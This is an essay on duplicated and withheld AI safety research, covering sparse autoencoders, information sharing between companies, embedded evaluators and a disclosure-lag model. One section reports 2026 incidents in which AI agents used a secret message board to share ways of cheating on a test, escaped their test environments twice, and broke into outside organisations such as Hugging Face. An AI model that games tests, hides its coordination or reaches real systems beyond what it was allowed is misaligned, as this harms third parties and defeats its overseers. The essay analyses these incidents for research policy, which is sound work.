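The count of published papers can also misrank companies' research priorities. Delaney and colleagues point out that interpretability research is relatively harmless to publish, while some work on making models resist attack could help attackers defeat those defences. Suppose companies published 80% of their interpretability projects but only 20% of their projects on robustness, which is how well a model copes with unusual or hostile input. The 19 interpretability papers would then represent about 24 projects, and the 10 robustness papers would represent 50.

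These studies also omit some published work. Delaney and colleagues included only papers that a company's website linked to or whose titles contained certain keywords. A researcher who knew Google DeepMind's interpretability work estimated that their dataset contained only about half of it. Strauss and colleagues left out system cards, the long reports that companies publish with new models, although these often contain safety results that appear nowhere else.

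In the larger study, safety papers made up about 15% of the companies' generative AI papers and 12% of the universities'. (These percentages assume that the study's totals for other generative AI papers exclude safety papers, since the figures do not add up otherwise.) The higher corporate percentage does not show that companies were more open, because a company that published only a tenth of its safety work would still have a high percentage if it published almost nothing else.

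Neither study can measure duplication, because that would require comparing individual results, and outsiders cannot read the relevant results inside companies. Borjas and Doran would similarly have had to compare individual theorems to measure duplication.

### Sparse autoencoders

Work by an outside team and Anthropic visibly overlapped in 2023, when both showed that sparse autoencoders could find understandable features inside language models. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, apparently because the model represents more concepts than it has neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second, much smaller network meant to separate these concepts.

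If x is a list of activity levels at one point in the model, the autoencoder calculates

f = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = Vf + c

where f is a longer list of features, x̂ is an attempt to reconstruct x, and ReLU changes negative numbers to zero. Training adjusts W, V, b and c to make

‖x − x̂‖² + λΣfᵢ

as small as possible. The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction. The second adds up the features and multiplies the total by a chosen number λ, which pushes most of them to zero. With luck, each feature that remains active corresponds to one recognisable thing, such as Arabic script.

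Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues, most of them outside the large companies, posted their paper in September 2023, and Anthropic published a longer study about three weeks later. The two groups must have done most of their work before they could read each other's papers, but they shared a starting point. Anthropic had discussed the general approach publicly in September 2022, and one of Cunningham's co-authors had published early results with other colleagues that December.

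Little of this work was wasted. The outside team tested small models that anyone could download, while Anthropic studied its own one-layer model in more detail. The agreement between their results made it more credible that the method would work elsewhere. The barrier to communication was the ordinary delay before publication, and both papers were out within a month.

Failures are more likely to go unpublished, but in March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that sparse autoencoders had done badly at the practical task of detecting harmful intent in users' requests. A linear probe, which is just a weighted sum of the model's activity levels, worked better, particularly on requests unlike those in its training data. The team said it would give sparse autoencoder research lower priority.

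The team published this result days before the *Financial Times* reported on the company's tighter rules, so those rules had not stopped the team from reporting a failure. But sparse autoencoders were not a commercial product, and a result that made Gemini look bad might have met more resistance.

The report gave other teams a reason to try the simple method first. How much work it saved depends on how many of them were about to repeat the experiment, and whether any had already failed without saying so. Krieger could measure how drug companies responded to a competitor's failure because they list their trials, but interpretability researchers have no such register. Other teams had good reason to continue with different uses, since failure at one task is weak evidence about the others, just as a drug can fail against one disease and help with another.

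### Agents that reached real systems during tests

In 2026 several developers discovered that AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) had broken into real organisations' computers during tests of the agents' hacking skills. Several of the cases were very similar, so disclosing one earlier might have prevented another.

The Philadelphia Inquirer's *They said they would build AI safely. Then it went rogue* describes an incident that OpenAI disclosed at a security conference in August. In May and June, a group of its agents used a secret message board to share ways of cheating on a test, and eventually got onto the internet. Staff noticed and cleaned up the affected system, but two days later the agents got out again without anyone at OpenAI noticing.

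The second escape led to a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 dates the break-in to 11–13 July. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that unknown AI agents had attacked it. OpenAI learned of the attack from this announcement, and by 20 July it had found that the agents were probably its own.

Anthropic announced on 30 July that its models had broken into three outside organisations. An Anadolu Agency report that month said the tests went back to April. Meta and OpenAI then described cases in which a model was supposed to attack a fictitious company but attacked a real one with the same name. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* notes that OpenAI's case closely resembled the one Anthropic had disclosed the week before.

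The cases were similar because the same contractor, Irregular, had helped with the tests at all three companies, so they are poor evidence that separate companies will independently make the same mistake. Meta and Anthropic both said Irregular had set up the tests incorrectly and given the models internet access. A person familiar with the cases told Axios that the access was deliberate but that the companies had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards.

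In these cases, slow detection probably did more harm than secrecy. OpenAI and Anthropic both said that their staff initially did not notice when models broke out, so they could not have warned anyone at the time. If anyone had noticed the first case in April, Irregular, as a shared contractor, could have corrected its tests for every client without publishing anything.

The first escape at OpenAI also shows the limits of a warning. By the time staff had cleaned up the affected system, they knew agents could escape, but they still missed the second escape two days later. A public announcement might have led other companies to check their own tests, but it would not have given OpenAI any new information.

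More disclosures quickly followed the first public cases. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported 19 attempts by Anthropic and OpenAI models to compromise real people or organisations during its tests in July. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off some safeguards. One likely reason for the cluster is that the early disclosures acted as an existence signal, in this case of a failure, and prompted other testers to search their records.

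Developers and testers have since begun to share what they learned. OpenAI said it was working with Irregular on a paper about containing models during tests. The institute said it was building tighter network controls and real-time monitoring. A smaller developer that never worked with Irregular could use that advice without first experiencing a break-in.

### How results pass between companies

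Anyone can read a published paper, but companies also share results in less public ways. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced that they had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and potentially dangerous capabilities. This would include an account of agents escaping from a test, but probably not disappointing results from an interpretability experiment. The full agreement is not public, so outsiders cannot tell what companies must share or how quickly.

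In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's publicly available models using their own safety tests, and both published their findings that August. This reduced duplication because neither company had to recreate the other's tests to learn how its own models would do on them. The exchange did not give either company the other's unpublished methods or results from failed experiments.

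Researchers also take knowledge with them when they change employers. Hoagy Cunningham, for example, later joined Anthropic. Buck Shlegeris, who heads the safety nonprofit Redwood Research, writes in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* that a lot of information also spreads through informal conversations between companies. He says he often hears gossip about one company from friends at another. Safety researchers usually tell him only what their employers would approve of, but other researchers occasionally reveal what seem to be important secrets.

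These conversations became riskier in autumn 2026, when OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The company suspected them of leaking information about its models' design to an outside safety researcher, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. OpenAI said they had broken clear rules on sensitive information and that it had not fired them for raising safety concerns.

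The researchers disputed this. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he said OpenAI had told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that Balesni denied ever sharing the company's intellectual property.

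OpenAI has not published the evidence that would settle the dispute. Whoever is right, the firings give other employees a reason to say less to outsiders, and the three researchers warned that this was already happening. The firings may also disrupt cooperation between companies. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, quotes an observer who says the three were central to efforts to create a cross-company standard for keeping models' reasoning open to monitoring.

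### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give independent evaluators much deeper access to their work. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose earlier in development. Apollo tests models for deception and wanted to become one of these evaluators, so it has an interest in the argument, but the timing of the incident supports it.

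Anthropic announced in October that it had started to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic staff may share most information with the team, but The Wall Street Journal reports an exception for categories such as model architecture. In November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo and two other organisations. Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the agreements in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

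The evaluators' main task is to judge risks, but they may be able to publish general findings that save other companies some duplicated work. Apollo, for example, plans two reports on OpenAI, including one on whether training gives models an incentive to subvert their developers. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

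Companies worry that evaluators will share too much of what they learn. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, measures under discussion in October included having employees watch evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. METR now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it may know that one is repeating an experiment that failed at the other and be unable to say so.

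Even an evaluator who keeps every promise may reveal something about one company's research by asking another company an unusually well-informed question. The Nth Country Experiment allowed only written communication for much the same reason. Companies could instead circulate sensitive safety results among a limited group, as Breit's committee did with fission papers. This would let them learn from each other's failures without telling the public, but they would have to trust their competitors to use the results only for safety.

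OpenAI redacted nonpublic information from METR and Redwood Research's joint report on the Hugging Face incident. The two groups spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit. Evaluators who need a company's permission to return have a reason to be tactful. METR and Redwood stood by their findings, but told Reuters that they had taken care not to deter other developers from inviting outsiders in.

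### How far ahead insiders are

Shlegeris has estimated the overall size of the barrier: access to one company's private information would be as useful for making AI go well as seeing 2.5 months into the future. He reports that company employees he asked gave similar answers, but he did not do a proper survey.

He thinks insiders' most important advantage is in safety work. They know much more than outsiders about the problems that arise in training and how their company deals with them, and outsiders know very little about how companies train a model's character. He considers technical secrets about model design the least important, partly because open-weight models reveal many of them.

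Shlegeris's estimate describes a well-connected researcher in 2026, and most academics probably lag further behind. Insiders know little about competing companies beyond rumour, so a safety team at one developer may know little more about another's results than he does.

His 2.5 months can serve as the lag in the disclosure-lag model, purely for illustration. Suppose one company has a safety method and teams at five others are looking for it. Each team would need six months on average to find it, and all keep their results private.

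| Disclosure lag | Expected rediscoveries | Repeated effort (team-years) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.5 months (Shlegeris's estimate) | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| 6 months (the reported DeepMind embargo) | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| 2 years | 4.9 | 2.5 |

Even the shortest lag wastes almost a year of one team's work for each such method. The number of teams and the six-month average are guesses, so the table shows only how quickly the waste might grow with the lag. The table also applies a 2.5-month delay to every result, although Shlegeris was estimating the value of all private information together.

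The lead may matter more now than when he estimated it. METR concluded that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). If research at all the companies in the example doubled in speed, each team would need three months on average, and a lag of 2.5 months would produce 2.8 rediscoveries instead of 1.7. The repeated effort would fall slightly, to 0.7 team-years, because teams would finish sooner.

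The METR report surprised many informed outsiders. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year. But Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 times about six weeks earlier, so some of the surprise came from people overlooking or doubting a public document.

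Unreleased models may also be widening the gap. According to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, Axios reported in November 2026 that such models at OpenAI and Anthropic were far more capable than the public ones, citing people familiar with internal discussions. Researchers who can study only public models may then miss problems that insiders see every day. Shlegeris had expected competition to shrink this lead in the short term by forcing companies to release models quickly, but thought it could grow again if AI sped up a company's research enough to put it comfortably ahead.

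### Is repeated safety research a waste?

Few people have the skills for this work, and Delaney and colleagues warn that funders may waste money if they ignore what companies are likely to do. Secrecy can also leave users of other companies' models unprotected. Autonomous-vehicle companies treat crash data as a competitive advantage, and AI companies could do the same with a method that makes their models more reliable. IBM's silence about differential cryptanalysis similarly left users of other ciphers exposed.

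Publishing safety research would often save less work than it seems, because much of the work depends on the model. A company that reads about sparse autoencoders still has to train them on its own model, and somebody has to rerun safety tests after each major update. If a method takes two months to devise and ten months to adapt to a new model, publishing it saves the next company two of the twelve months.

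Outsiders who repeat a company's research can also provide a useful check on its conclusions. When Anthropic redacts the evidence behind a conclusion, readers have to trust METR's judgement of material they cannot see. An outside team that reaches the same conclusion using public models gives readers evidence they can examine. The check is weaker if outsiders work only on small models, since a result may not hold for the large ones that companies use.

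Some findings would be dangerous to publish. Details of how to get past a model's safeguards would help people who want to misuse it, and a future model might learn to recognise a test from a published description of it. McCandlish's worry about speeding up competitors is different, because private sharing between companies would not solve it and might make it worse.

These dangers do not apply equally to everything companies withhold. A report that a detection method failed at a particular task is of little use to attackers if nobody relies on the method. Describing a mistake in setting up a test is also fairly safe once somebody has corrected it. Such failures seem the best candidates for immediate publication, but researchers have the least incentive to write them up. It makes more sense to share methods of breaking safeguards through the Frontier Model Forum, so that other developers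 can repair their models before attackers learn of the weakness.

Commercial sensitivity is the weakest reason to withhold a safety method from other developers. The company may lose an advantage by sharing the method, but the public would get safer models. The reason is stronger when the method also makes models more capable, as training with human feedback did. Companies and outsiders may disagree in good faith about which methods do this.

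### When a company may already have the result

Outside researchers can rarely find out whether a company has already solved the problem they are working on. If one has, their work mainly helps others get the solution sooner, such as competing developers, academics, or government testers who need a method they can inspect. The company itself gains little except confirmation of its result.

The model gives a rough idea of how much sooner. Without the outsider, everyone else waits for the full disclosure lag D. With one outside team that has a discovery rate h and publishes at once, they wait on average (1 − e^(−hD))/h. The time gained is therefore

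D − (1 − e^(−hD))/h

For a team that would need six months on average to repeat the work, the gain is about two weeks if the lag is 2.5 months, just over two months if the lag is six months, and a year and a half if the company would keep the result secret for two years. The value of repeating a company's internal work therefore rises much faster than the lag.

Even if the average lag is 2.5 months, a few results could stay secret for years. For example, if nine in ten results were published immediately and the tenth after 25 months, the average would still be 2.5 months. An outside team working on a randomly chosen result would then make it public nearly two months earlier on average, about four times the gain if every result had a 2.5-month lag.

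The value of an outside team's work depends as much on how many other outsiders are studying the problem as on how long a company would keep its result secret. If nine equally able outside teams are already working on the problem and would publish immediately, a tenth brings the result forward by only about two days, however long the company would have kept it secret. The best problems for an outside team are therefore ones that few other outsiders are studying and that companies have little reason to publish on.

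In 2024, Delaney and colleagues suggested that companies may neglect some subjects altogether, including designs that are safe from the start and interactions between AI systems. Outside researchers who study these subjects are less likely to duplicate companies' work. However, the incidents of 2026 have probably given companies a strong interest in how agents behave together.

The time gained matters little if nobody can use the result. A method that requires access to a company's internal systems may help only the few companies that could have developed it themselves. A method that works on open-weight models can help many developers with smaller safety teams, who are the least likely to hear about it through rumour or a job change.
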